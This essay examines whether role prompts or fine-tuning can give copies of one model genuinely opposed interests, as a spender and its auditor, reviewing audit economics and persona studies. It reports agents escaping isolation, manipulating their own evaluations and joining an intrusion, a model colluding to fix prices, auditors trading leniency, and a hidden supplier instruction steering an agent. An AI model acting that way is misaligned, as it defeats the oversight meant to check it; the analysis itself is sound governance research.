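# Whether fine-tuning or role assignment can give one base model genuinely rival interests

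## Why checks need opposed interests, and how one model comes to fill two offices

A spending office buys goods and services for a public body and pays the bills. Its auditor later checks the orders, invoices and payments and reports any problems. Governments keep the two apart because people who spend public money have reasons to hide their mistakes, and sometimes their thefts, so somebody else should have reasons to find them. AI agents, which are language models that use software tools and act for long stretches without a human approving each step, can now do much of the work of both offices. Suppose a government staffs both with agents built from one base model, a shared starting model that each office instructs or retrains for its own purposes. If the agents in both offices favour the same outcomes, the audit may amount to one party checking itself, even though the offices are formally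 separate.

Two offices have rival interests when each has a stable disposition to favour outcomes that the other disfavours, and acts on it as well as talking about it. Such rivalry mostly arises on its own among human officials, but someone has to create it between copies of one model.

### Madison's argument

The best-known argument for building government out of rival offices comes from James Madison in *The Federalist 51* (1788), a newspaper essay supporting ratification of the US Constitution. (Alexander Hamilton also claimed authorship, though internal evidence points to Madison.) Madison argues that written limits do not stop the branches of government from exceeding their powers, so the structure of the government has to, and that each branch therefore needs "a will of its own". Members of one branch should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of another, and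 they should not depend on another branch for their pay, since judges whose salaries the legislature controlled, for example, would be independent in name only.

These rules cut ties between offices, but an official with no ties to the other branches may still have no reason to resist them. Madison therefore adds what he calls the great security, which is to give the people who run each branch "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist encroachment. A veto is one such means. The motive comes from joining "the interest of the man" to "the constitutional rights of the place". An official whose income, standing and ambitions all depend on the powers of an office will defend those powers for selfish reasons, so the scheme doesn't require anyone to be public-spirited. This is what "ambition must be made to counteract ambition" means in practice. Madison describes the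 policy as "supplying by opposite and rival interests, the defect of better motives", and he also sees it at work in the ordinary division of duties among lesser offices, a description that fits a spending office and its auditor.

Madison allows an exception for judges. They need unusual qualifications, so it may be better to let other branches choose them. He thinks this is safe because judges hold their posts permanently, which soon destroys any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them. An officeholder's own situation can therefore give them a separate will after they are appointed.

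It is hard to see what would give an AI agent a personal stake in its office. It has no salary to lose and no tenure to enjoy, and its operator can copy it, replace it or rewrite its instructions overnight. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) argues that human institutions often rely on lasting identities and reputations, which agents may lack, so principles that work for people are only a starting point for agents. Madison's argument assumes that an office-holder already wants things and that the office only has to direct those wants toward something useful.

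A public body sets up an audit because it does not want to rely on everyone's honesty. Rivalry is a remedy for bad motives, and Madison concedes that if men were angels, no government would be necessary. A well-trained model may not have bad motives, and an honest auditor agent would report what it found whether or not it had anything against the spending office. But assuming honesty is riskier with one base model than with two people, since a flaw in the spending agent's motives is likely to be present in the auditor too.

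### Different errors and different interests

People use "independent" for two properties of an auditor: independent errors, meaning it misses different things from the spender, and independent interests, meaning it wants to find what the spender wants hidden. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, quotes the accounting scholar DeAngelo's 1981 definition of audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach and reports it. Both properties fit this definition, since independent errors mainly help the auditor discover breaches, while its interests decide how hard it looks and whether it reports what it finds.

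Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat had the first property without the second. Heavily polluting plants there had to hire a private audit firm to measure their emissions. The firms had their own qualified teams, so they had no reason to miss what the plant's managers missed. But the plant chose the auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants, and sent independent technical staff to repeat the auditors' measurements. Under the ordinary arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as below the legal limit. For particulate matter, according to a summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit when 59% actually were. The auditors' readings also clustered just under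 the limit in a way that honest mistakes would not. They put nearly three quarters of the plants there, while the repeat measurements put only 19% there.

For about half the plants, the experiment changed who auditors had to please by assigning them at random and paying them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff rechecked a fifth of the readings, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more. False reports of compliance fell by 80%. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so a difference in skill cannot explain the result.

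The four changes were made together, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much each contributed. Plants in the old system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to carry out properly, which suggests that some auditors never took the readings, rather than taking them and suppressing the results. Both problems arose because the customer did not want the truth.

This is somewhat encouraging for someone who has to staff two offices from one model, because the same auditors, with the same training, behaved very differently when the terms of their work changed. But the auditors already cared about income and future business, and the reform redirected that concern. It is harder to know whether a model has any comparable concern to redirect.

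Shared models also bring back the problem of shared errors, which Gujarat's auditors did not have. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade two kinds of independence separately: who controls the auditor, and which technical components, such as the model family and software tools, it shares with the system it audits. In their worked case, an agent matches purchase orders against invoices and delivery receipts and raises an exception when they disagree. If a supplier hides an instruction in a note that makes the agent drop an exception, the same instruction will tend to work on an auditing agent from the same model family.

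Adding auditors from the same model family does not help much, because they all miss some of the same faults. Let γ be the probability that a fault is of a kind every agent in the family misses, and let q be the probability that an agent independently misses any other fault. Then k auditors from the family all miss a fault with probability γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ, which approaches γ as k grows. If a single auditor misses 10% of faults and the whole family shares nine tenths of those misses, adding auditors from the family cannot bring the share of missed faults below 9%.

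Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how often an audit would both catch and report a duplicate invoice that the first agent had missed. An internal audit team using the same model family as the agent succeeds 5.9% of the time, and an outside firm using that family succeeds 8.9% of the time. The internal team's rate rises to 60% if it switches to technology that shares no learned component with the agent, such as a fixed rule-based check. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the values behind these percentages, so the figures illustrate the argument but don't measure any real audit. They also cite a measured result consistent with the argument, in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided roughly as much independent information as two.

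The grade for control describes the people who appoint, pay for and instruct the auditing agent, not what the agent itself favours. Even an auditor run by a regulator could have the same dispositions as the agent it audits. Shared errors and a lack of opposed interests also need different remedies. Buying the auditor from another vendor targets shared errors but may do nothing to oppose the interests, as the Gujarat firms showed with human staff. Giving two copies of one model opposed interests could make the auditor check more carefully and report more, but it would still have the same blind spots as the agent it audits.

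### What "one model" means, and what can change it

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns the text it receives into the text it produces. In pretraining, the first stage of setting the weights, developers adjust them until the model is good at predicting what comes next in a huge collection of books, web pages, code and conversations. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the resulting pretrained model to an author, because predicting a story well requires some grasp of what its characters believe and want. In its example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A pretrained version of Claude continued the passage, and in the finished text David protects his own ambitions by giving a lukewarm reference. One set of weights can therefore represent two people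 with opposed interests in the same paragraph. This is probably the best reason to think that one model could fill two rival offices, but it is far from proof, because an author can write both sides of a quarrel without having a stake in either.

Post-training comes next. Developers adjust the weights again, using dialogues between a user and an assistant, to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. This turns the pretrained model into an assistant with a fairly settled character. Marks and colleagues reserve "base model" for a model that has only had pretraining. In the example of the two offices, the term more broadly means whatever model both offices start from. A government that buys a commercial product will normally start from one the developer has already post-trained.

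Such a model has a default persona, the character it shows when nobody assigns it a role. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried to locate this persona by instructing three models to play 275 roles, recording the models' internal activity, and looking for the main ways in which the roles differed. The largest difference ran from fantastical characters, such as ghosts and bards, to roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant. The default persona lay close to the evaluators and reviewers. It already resembles an auditor in some respects, so it is not neutral between the two offices. A model told to be an auditor might therefore behave convincingly while having changed very little.

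A role prompt is text placed before the conversation that tells the model which office, character or goal it has. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the same model can fill both offices, with one prompt for the spender and another for the auditor. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes the prompt that requests a persona from the pattern of behaviour the model then expresses. An administrator can easily inspect the auditor's prompt, but will learn only what somebody asked for.

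Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights. Post-training is itself largely fine-tuning, done by the developer. An office could train its own copy of the base model on examples of good audit work, and the two offices would then run on different weights derived from the same base model. An adapter is a version of this that takes fewer resources. The base model's weights stay fixed, training changes only a small set of added weights, and the software loads one set for the auditor and another for the spender.

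An operator can create the opposition through role prompts, through separate fine-tuning, with or without adapters, or by rewarding the offices for opposite results. Under the third method, the spending agent might score points when a payment goes through, and the auditing agent when it exposes a payment that should not have. Training then strengthens whatever behaviour raised each agent's score, so this method also changes the weights. Training on examples shows an agent what a tough auditor does, while training on rewards leaves it to discover what scores well, which may be unwelcome behaviour. An auditor can find every fault by flagging every invoice, which is why Ghanem and Al-Bander want audit reports to give the rate of false alarms next to the rate of detection, wherever anyone has measured them. If an operator only announces a scoring rule in the prompt and never trains on it, no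 weights change, and the rule is just another role prompt.

### Governments that already share models

The two offices are a simplified example, but governments are moving towards something like it. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, expect that once AI systems match skilled adults across most mental work, agencies will by default hand most administrative tasks to what they call artificial bureaucrats. They see large gains in cost, scale and quality. Alongside worries about transparency and accountability, they briefly raise the concern that human officials bring motivations and loyalties to their posts, and it "remains unclear whether AI agents can reliably emulate these same commitments". On Madison's account this concern deserves more weight, because those motivations make one office resist another.

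Model sharing is further along. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* notes that offices in every branch of the US government use the same handful of leading models. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for federal agencies, signed agreements for ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude and Gemini, and congressional offices largely use the same commercial products as the public. The commentary is mainly about the risk of secret loyalties, where somebody has trained a model to advance a particular actor's interests whenever it gets the chance. If the base model in the example had a secret loyalty, both offices would inherit it, and neither would have a reason to report it.

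The Foundation proposes a Madisonian remedy for the way models are tested. Evaluators inside the executive branch have good reason to catch a model that favours its developer, but much less reason to catch one that favours the executive. The Foundation therefore wants Congress to set up an evaluator outside that branch, perhaps in the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency that answers to Congress. The human evaluators would then have an interest opposed to the executive's. If that office tested models using agents built on the same few models, the question of whether such agents can have rival interests would arise again, this time about the evaluator's own agents.

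Other proposals divide powers among the agents directly. *AgentCity* (2026) describes an economy of AI agents in which separate branches make rules, execute them and judge disputes. Agents control the first branch, software the second and humans the third, and automatically enforced contracts stop any branch from taking over another's functions. In Madison's terms, these contracts are constitutional means. They can block a forbidden action, but an auditor allowed to open a file may still have no inclination to do so.

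Giving agents separate tasks has already failed to keep them apart at least once. Törnberg reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests were supposed to work in isolation but found an unauthorised channel. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and organised efforts to manipulate their own evaluations. About 700 of them joined an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information about how the tests worked. Despite their separate tasks, the agents came to pursue shared objectives that nobody had assigned. But nobody had given them opposed roles either, so the episode cannot show whether a spender and an auditor would have done the same.

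## Deciding what would count as a rival interest

Suppose a public body requires a second signature on any purchase above $10,000. The spending agent pays a supplier $9,500 on Monday and another $9,500 on Tuesday, for what looks like a single order. Every invoice matches its purchase order and delivery receipt. The auditing agent's role prompt includes instructions to be sceptical and to check that these documents agree, but nothing about split purchases.

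The auditor might approve both payments in a stern report that warns about public money, in which case only its tone has changed. It might write an equally forceful memo for or against the payments, depending on which it is asked for. It can then argue a position, as a debating student can, without favouring either result. Or it might reject every payment that lacks a receipt, because its prompt requires this, but approve the split purchase, and stop checking receipts once the prompt is removed. That auditor has a goal, but the goal covers only what the prompt spells out. Finally, it might notice the two payments, ask why they were made a day apart, and report them. The prompt didn't cover this choice, so something more general is guiding the auditor, roughly a preference for hidden faults to become known.

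In a week when the spending office did nothing unusual, all of these auditors could report much the same findings. A goal that depends on the prompt is still useful, since the prompt can stay in place for as long as the agent works. The more general preference might also disappear with the prompt, but while it lasts, it covers cases the prompt's author didn't think of.

This way of telling the auditors apart fits a common philosophical account of desire. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Stalnaker's version, on which a person who desires something is disposed to do whatever would help bring it about if their beliefs were true. The disposition also covers circumstances that never arise, so an auditor that has never seen a split purchase can still want split purchases exposed, as long as it would report one. Some philosophers also require a disposition to have conscious experiences,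 but Stalnaker's version requires only the disposition to act.

### Five criteria

An auditor's interest rivals the spending office's to the extent that it meets five criteria.

1. It appears in unforeseen cases. The auditor reports the split purchase, or a supplier who turns out to be the approving official's cousin, though nobody told it to look for either.
2. It lasts. The auditor treats the four-hundredth invoice as it treated the fourth, even after a long exchange with the spending office.
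3. It holds when acting on it costs something that the default persona values. Developers train models to be helpful, so the auditor has to be willing to hold up a payment that a school is waiting for.
4. It withstands the other office's offers and arguments. The auditor drops a finding when the spending office produces the missing receipt, but keeps it when the spending office offers to speed up next month's paperwork, or pleads that they are all on the same side.
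5. It opposes the spending office's aims instead of merely differing from them. Where the spending office would rather a fault stayed hidden, the auditor would rather it came out.

The third criterion is needed because the default persona is already fairly honest. If the auditor reports a fault that the default persona would also have reported, we learn nothing about whether the role added an interest. We can learn this only from cases where the role and the default persona would lead to different actions, and in those cases the model sometimes follows the default persona. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Gemma-3-27B a prompt describing a man who enjoys cruelty, then asked what makes a meaningful life. In one transcript, the model refused to play the man, called itself a harmless AI assistant and recommended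 empathy and personal growth. An auditor's role is much less objectionable, so a flat refusal is unlikely, but the model could still follow the default persona in smaller conflicts without anyone noticing.

Opposed preferences are also rarer than merely different ones. Gilg and colleagues offered Gemma many pairs of tasks and used its choices to score how much it favoured each task. They then repeated this under prompts for different characters and correlated the characters' scores. A correlation of 1 means two characters' scores rise and fall together exactly, 0 means one character's scores don't help predict the other's, and −1 means the two are exactly opposed. Among the seven characters they studied most closely, including the default persona, most pairs had weakly positive correlations. The highest was 0.51, between a mathematician and a power-hungry strategist, and the lowest was −0.27,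 between a slacker and the cruel character. In an earlier round with fifteen prompted characters, only the cruel one's preferences ran against the default persona's. This wasn't true even of a contrarian prompted to want the opposite of what most people would choose.

So it seems easy to get a different character from a prompt and harder to get an opposed one. The figures don't show whether this holds for the two offices, because they average over thousands of tasks, from algebra to fiction. A spender and an auditor need to be opposed only about whether faults are revealed, and could agree on nearly everything else. An administrator who finds the opposition too weak might try a longer and richer description of the auditor, but this could backfire. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, found that more elaborate persona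 descriptions made personas less distinct, both in the models' internal activity and in their behaviour.

### Whose interest it would be

It is clear who holds each interest when there are two human officials, but less clear when there are two agents made from one base model. If the interests belong to the model itself, one party holds both offices and is only acting out a dispute between them.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that the model itself has no interests. They describe it as a simulator, which produces characters by continuing a text in whatever way fits the text so far. A character can appear to have beliefs and goals, but the simulator has none. They write that "it is role-play all the way down", meaning that there is no true voice beneath the characters to uncover.

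Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object at the start and sticks to it, but a model normally picks nothing and just keeps each answer consistent with the earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks for the object, and then regenerates the model's reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits the answers. A model that wrote the object down in a hidden note would avoid this. They think characters work the same way. At any point, a range of characters fits the conversation so far, and each new line narrows that range.

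This is partly good news for the two offices, because no hidden party has a stake in both. But it also means that nothing commits the auditor to a particular character. A short role prompt fits both a tenacious official and one who gives in after two rounds of excuses, and the model may not have to produce one or the other until the split purchase. Shanahan and colleagues also note that the conversation can extend or overwrite the brief description in the prompt. The spending agent therefore helps define the auditor's character whenever it sends the auditor a message.

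The agent's own earlier replies matter too. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as conscious. They left the text unchanged but shifted the model's stored internal record of its own turns towards the default persona. When they asked the model who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials before the edit and a language model in all ten after it. The experiment, which they call preliminary, suggests that a model takes its current character partly from the character it has already been playing. For the same reason, an auditor that conceded a few early points might become more inclined to concede later ones.

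Shanahan and colleagues write about pretrained models and warn that fine-tuning may blur the line between simulator and character. A government would usually start from a post-trained model, whose behavior the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues tries to explain. Their view is that post-training refines one of the many characters a pretrained model can simulate, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished product behaves. On this view, training on an example makes the Assistant more like a character who would behave that way. If developers train a model to write insecure code that nobody requested, it becomes malicious in unrelated conversations. If the requests in the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code, the wider malice does not appear, because complying with such a request is not a sign of bad character.

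The persona selection model makes it harder to treat the auditor's interests as rival ones than the pure role-play account does. Post-training has already made the Assistant the default character, so the role prompt no longer draws on a neutral stock of characters. Either a separate auditor character replaces the Assistant, or the Assistant plays the auditor as an actor plays a part, in which case the same character is both the auditor and the one being audited.

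Beckmann and Butlin's distinction between roles and personas suggests that the second case is more likely for a prompted auditor. They use "persona" only for a stable profile that a model tends to settle into and resists leaving, and they find partial evidence for only three: the helpful assistant, an evil character, and one that claims to be conscious. Roles seem much shallower. In the research they review, a model can play Charles Darwin convincingly while its internal representations of what is true stay largely unchanged. An assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, though a model pushed more deeply into the part does not.

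### Goals outside the persona

Marks and colleagues also ask whether understanding the Assistant is enough, or whether something besides the persona has goals. They describe a range of views without choosing between them.

The view at one extreme is that the model is like an operating system that runs characters and wants nothing itself. Every goal would then belong to some character, so a spender and an auditor could be as opposed as any two people in a novel. The view at the other extreme is that the model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and has aims of its own. The spender and the auditor would then both be masks on one creature, and their rivalry would last only while it served the creature's aims.

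An intermediate idea is that post-training builds a simple router, which picks the character to present. If developers train a model to keep users engaged, the router might learn to switch to whichever character holds the user's attention, even if no character has that aim. Similarly, a router shaped by years of user approval might pick agreeable characters for both offices. Marks and colleagues also consider that the model may be simulating a whole story, whose plot can take a turn that no character in it intends. For instance, a story about an auditor and a spender could end in a reconciliation that neither of them sought.

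In one of their experiments, the default persona's preferences affected what the model wrote in a user's voice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given an unfinished message in which a user promises to set one of two tasks depending on a coin flip. Heads means a probability puzzle, which the model likes, and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the result, and Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 variants, the post-trained model favoured the result that led to the preferred task, while its pretrained version typically stayed near even odds. The Assistant's preferences could presumably also affect the lines the model writes for an auditor and a spender, and push both in the same direction. Marks and colleagues point out that most of the views above can explain the result, including the operating-system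 view if the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes.

Gilg and colleagues tested more directly for a single agent behind the characters. They used the default persona's choices alone to build a probe, a formula that estimates from a model's internal activity how much it favours a task. The default persona's preferences correlate at about −0.15 with the cruel character's, yet the probe's estimates for the cruel character correlated at 0.24 with that character's actual preferences. The characters therefore seem to share some of the machinery for representing preferences, even though they prefer different things. If there were one agent behind them all, probes trained on different characters should have made errors biased towards the same hidden preferences. Instead, each probe's errors were biased towards the preferences of the character it was trained on, with no special bias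 towards the default persona.

This is only modest evidence against the shoggoth, since it comes from one mid-sized model and one kind of choice. When Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, into a sadist, probes barely transferred between the sadist and the default persona. Retraining may therefore produce more separate preferences than prompting does, although the change of model could also explain the difference. For the two offices, values carried over from the default persona into both seem a more pressing problem than a hidden agent controlling both.

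### Whether conduct in the role is enough

A practical administrator might reply that all of this asks for more than we ask of people. A human spender and auditor may have gone to the same university and read the same newspaper, and nobody checks whether the auditor is opposed to the spender deep down. Their rivalry comes from the incentives of their offices, as Madison thought it should. On this view, the institution only needs an auditing agent to behave reliably like an auditor while it holds the post.

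Much of this is right. The Gujarat auditors became more truthful when their terms of work changed, though they were the same people. We can also describe an agent's aims without deciding whether it has a mind. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, suggests that we interact with quasi-agents that have quasi-desires, and that each is tied to a thread of conversation, not to the underlying model. On that view, a spender and an auditor running in separate conversations would be two quasi-agents even if they shared the same weights. Shanahan and colleagues concede that once an agent can send email or move money, the difference between playing at acting for itself and really doing so starts to look "a little moot". A role-playing auditor that blocks a payment still prevents the supplier from being paid. It also matters little if the disposition disappears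 with the prompt, since nobody expects human auditors to keep auditing after they resign.

But the reply relies on incentives, which human officials have and agents may lack. An incentive covers cases that nobody wrote down. An auditor who will lose her job if a fraud is discovered later has a reason to look for every kind of fraud, including kinds her manual leaves out. An agent with a role prompt is guided by the wording of the prompt and the model's existing tendencies.

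This matters most when the instructions don't cover a situation. A human auditor and a human spender are then each guided by their own career, reputation and professional pride. Beckmann and Butlin describe a proposal by the philosophers Goldstein and Lederman to predict what language models do by assuming that they want to be helpful, honest and harmless, and that they also have any goals the prompt specifies. On this proposal, models in the two roles have the same wants once the prompt's goals no longer apply.

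Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose their own goals in an experiment borrowed from cognitive science (*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*). People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either exploited a single solution or performed surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved similarly. Giving the models personas helped only a little. The task is very different from auditing, and newer models may do better, but the results suggest that two agents from one model will tend to make similar choices when they aren't given goals.

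Agents that want the same things may still produce a good audit if both are honest. But an honest spender would have admitted to the split purchase when asked, so the audit would be good because the agents were honest, and the rivalry would add nothing to it.

In the other hard case, both offices could gain by agreeing. Suppose the auditor's prompt tells it to close cases quickly and the spender's tells it to pay suppliers on time. The auditor could pass a doubtful batch in return for fast answers to its other queries, and both agents would be following their instructions. Human rivals make such deals too, as Gujarat's plants and auditors did under the old arrangement. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, running a business with instructions to maximise profits, colluded with other sellers to fix prices. Its goal conflicted with theirs, but in pursuing it effectively,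 the model found that all the sellers would do better by cooperating at the customers' expense.

An agent can therefore act consistently in its role and still fail as a check, if the role's goal lets it bargain over what the public cares about. The auditor must do worse by its own goal whenever a fault stays hidden, and the spender must have nothing to offer that would make up for the loss. If an agent kept to such a goal for as long as it held the post, even in cases its instructions never mentioned, the administrator would be right that conduct in the role is enough.

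## Assigning the role by prompt

A role prompt is the cheapest way to set two offices against each other, and for an agency that rents a commercial model it may be the only way. The prompt can give an agent values, such as putting thoroughness before speed, or a goal, such as recovering as much misspent money as possible. Prompted values have held up badly in tests. Prompted goals have produced real conflict between agents, although the agents sometimes noticed that they could gain more by cooperating.

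### Prompted values

The early evidence came from mock political debates. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) set Republican agents against Democrat agents on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration, the topics that most divided the two parties in a 2023 Pew survey. A language model wrote life stories for 40 agents on each side, including their positions on all four topics. Some debates also had a default agent, prompted only with "You are an American", to represent the model's own leanings. Before each debate and after each round of replies, the agents rated how serious the problem was on a scale from 0 to 10. They could not see one another's ratings or their own earlier ones. The researchers ran each debate 40 times with different agents and averaged the results.

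The default agent kept its position, and the partisans moved towards it. It leaned Democrat on every topic except illegal immigration, and on those topics the Republican agents shifted a lot. When it leaned neither way, the two sides tended to meet in the middle. Most of the movement came in the first round of replies. On average, neither side moved past the default agent's position, so the model's own view seems to have limited how far each would compromise.

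The partisans shifted in the same way when the researchers left out the default agent, which suggests they weren't just accommodating a moderate third party. Republicans who talked only to other Republicans became more moderate, and so did Democrats among Democrats. Like-minded people tend to become more polarised instead, as groups of Labour or Conservative supporters did in an English experiment that Taubenfeld and colleagues cite. Two agents who already agree have no opposing view to accommodate, so the shift probably comes from the model they share. Several copies of one model staffing an audit office could soften their positions in the same way, even with no contact with the spending office.

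Taubenfeld and colleagues then fine-tuned the model without changing the role prompts. They asked a partisan agent 100 political questions, collected 20 answers to each, and trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on the 2,000 answers. After training on Republican answers, all the agents moved in the Republican direction, including the Democrats. Their ratings for climate change fell and their ratings for illegal immigration rose. Training on Democrat answers had the opposite effect. The default agent's final rating for racism fell from 8.4 to between 5.1 and 1.9, depending on how many weights the training could change, and to 0.4 when the researchers added a method that teaches a model to prefer one answer over another. So retraining a model that both offices share will probably move both of them, whatever their prompts.

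All of these models date from 2023, and Taubenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that what an agent tells an interviewer may not match how it argues. In a larger and more recent study, *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) judged the conversations themselves and found that most of the failure comes before any drift. They built 1,238 personas from people who had answered the World Values Survey, which covers topics such as religion, work and politics in dozens of countries. Each persona had a short biography, a randomly chosen way of talking, and a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival values, which put security first, to self-expression. The personas held 3,895 conversations on subjects such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age. Each persona took part in about six and carried a summary of its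 past discussions into the next one.

Atif and colleagues distinguish instantiation from retention. Instantiation is whether an agent shows its assigned values when it starts work, which they judged from its first two conversations. Retention is whether it keeps the values it showed at the start as the work goes on. An auditor that approves the first doubtful invoice it sees has failed at instantiation. If it stops that invoice but approves an identical one three months later, it has failed at retention.

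Another model, Gemini-3-Flash, judged which values each persona expressed in the conversations. Under the strict standard, a persona had to lean clearly in its assigned direction. The lenient standard also accepted a balanced position.

| Model | Failed to show assigned values at the start (strict / lenient) | Drifted later (strict / lenient) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.8% / 47.5% | 1.9% / 0.8% |
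| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 55.4% / 52.5% | 3.9% / 1.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 67.9% / 62.9% | 6.4% / 2.4% |

Atif and colleagues' results do not establish that a persona which is stable early on will last. They measure drift from a persona's initial behavior rather than from the behavior its prompt specified, so a persona that ignored its prompt throughout counts as stable. They also compare the start with the whole history, about a third of which is the first two conversations, and this overlap hides some of the drift. The test covers only six conversations of about ten turns each, which is short compared with how long an auditor would work.

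The two studies disagree less than they seem to. The partisan agents in Taubenfeld's study changed their positions mostly in the first round of replies. A judge who read two complete conversations before scoring anything would probably conclude that an agent that changed this early had never shown its values.

In all three models, a persuasive way of talking was the strongest predictor that a persona would fail to show its values. It multiplied the odds of failure by about three in Gemini and Gemma, and by about five in GPT-4o. Atif and colleagues suspect that an instruction to persuade brings out a generic style of argument, aimed at whatever sounds effective and acceptable. If so, telling an auditor to argue forcefully could weaken the values it is supposed to argue for.

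Biographies also made it harder for the models to portray a persona's values. In a smaller test with 82 personas, Atif and colleagues removed the demographic details, leaving only the values. The share of personas that passed the strict standard rose from 44.2% to 71% for GPT-4o and from 44.6% to 68.3% for Gemini, but only from 32.1% to 39% for Gemma. Part of the gain may come from the choice of personas. The 82 covered every combination of values evenly, while the full set had more people with moderate views, who were the hardest for the models to portray. Still, the result fits Bhattacharyya and colleagues' finding that elaborate descriptions make personas less distinct. A few sentences on what the auditor wants will probably work better than a detailed biography.

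The direction of a model's pull is harder to predict. Taubenfeld's agents mostly moved towards the Democrat position. In Atif's simulations, the share of personas with traditional, security-minded values grew from 10.3% to 18.4% with GPT-4o, and to nearly 40% with the other two models, while the share with moderate views on both scales shrank. Several rare combinations of values also became more common. An administrator can't assume that a model will return to a liberal default, and would have to measure the pull in the model the offices use.

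All these percentages depend on one model's reading of what other models wrote, and Atif and colleagues treat them as approximate. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Gemma-4-E4B is small enough to run on a single graphics card, so a government that buys a leading model today might do better. An office could easily repeat the test by giving a new auditing agent a few dozen cases with known faults on its first day, when most of the personas failed.

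### Arguing an assigned side

An auditor may not need to hold a view to argue for it. Lawyers argue for clients they privately think are wrong, and courts rely on them to do it well. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested how well models argue for views they don't hold. They collected 300 questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas, and asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) for their view on each question five times. They then reworded the questions, asked again, and kept the 145 on which every model's answers were consistent. The models debated these questions in pairs, with three turns each. In the main format, the speakers wrote at the same time, and each model argued both sides of every question. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winners.

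All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own view. Carro and colleagues rated them on a version of the Elo scale used in chess, where a higher number predicts more wins. Overall, o3 scored 110.7, Sonnet 4 scored 12.9, and GPT-4o and Gemini scored below zero. Ratings for GPT-4o and Gemini dropped especially sharply when they argued against their own view.

The judge makes this hard to interpret. Haiku tended to pick the same side of a given question whoever was arguing it, with 84.5% agreement across repeated debates, and Carro and colleagues think its own beliefs strongly influenced its choices. If Haiku shares many beliefs with the other models, a debater arguing its own view is often arguing for what the judge already believes, so the advantage might have little to do with conviction. Either way, a public body that used the same base model to read the audit reports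 would face a worse version of this problem, since the auditor, spender and reader would all start with the same opinions.

Carro and colleagues also had GPT-5-chat compare individual arguments, without telling it who wrote them or what the writer believed. It preferred the arguments that models had written against their own views, judging them clearer and more relevant, with more evidence and more attacks on the other side. A model can apparently argue just as well, or better, against its own view, so an aggressive, well-documented audit memo is poor evidence that the auditor favours one outcome.

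The models also adapted to their audience. Carro and colleagues let them choose which side to argue. The models often switched to the judge's side when given a description of a judge whose character suggested the opposite view to their own, but rarely switched when they knew nothing about the judge. An auditing agent that knows what its minister would like to hear could likewise argue for that view, and its prompt might well contain that information.

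### A manager and a shopkeeper

Goals allow a more practical test, because an observer can look at what the agents approve and refuse. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) comes close to the case of two offices in one organisation. Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put a Claude agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. Claudius lost money, and staff goaded it into selling at a loss. For the second phase, they gave it a manager called Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model. The project used Claude Sonnet 4 at first and Sonnet 4.5 later.

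Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report to it. Cash announced that it had to approve all financial decisions and told Claudius not to price anything below a 50% margin. It sounded like a strict manager, ending one message with "Execute with discipline. Build the empire."

Cash was less strict in what it approved. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, and Cash refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers, but it approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which gave up an item's whole price rather than part of it, as a discount would have. The shop began to make money, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite Cash's management.

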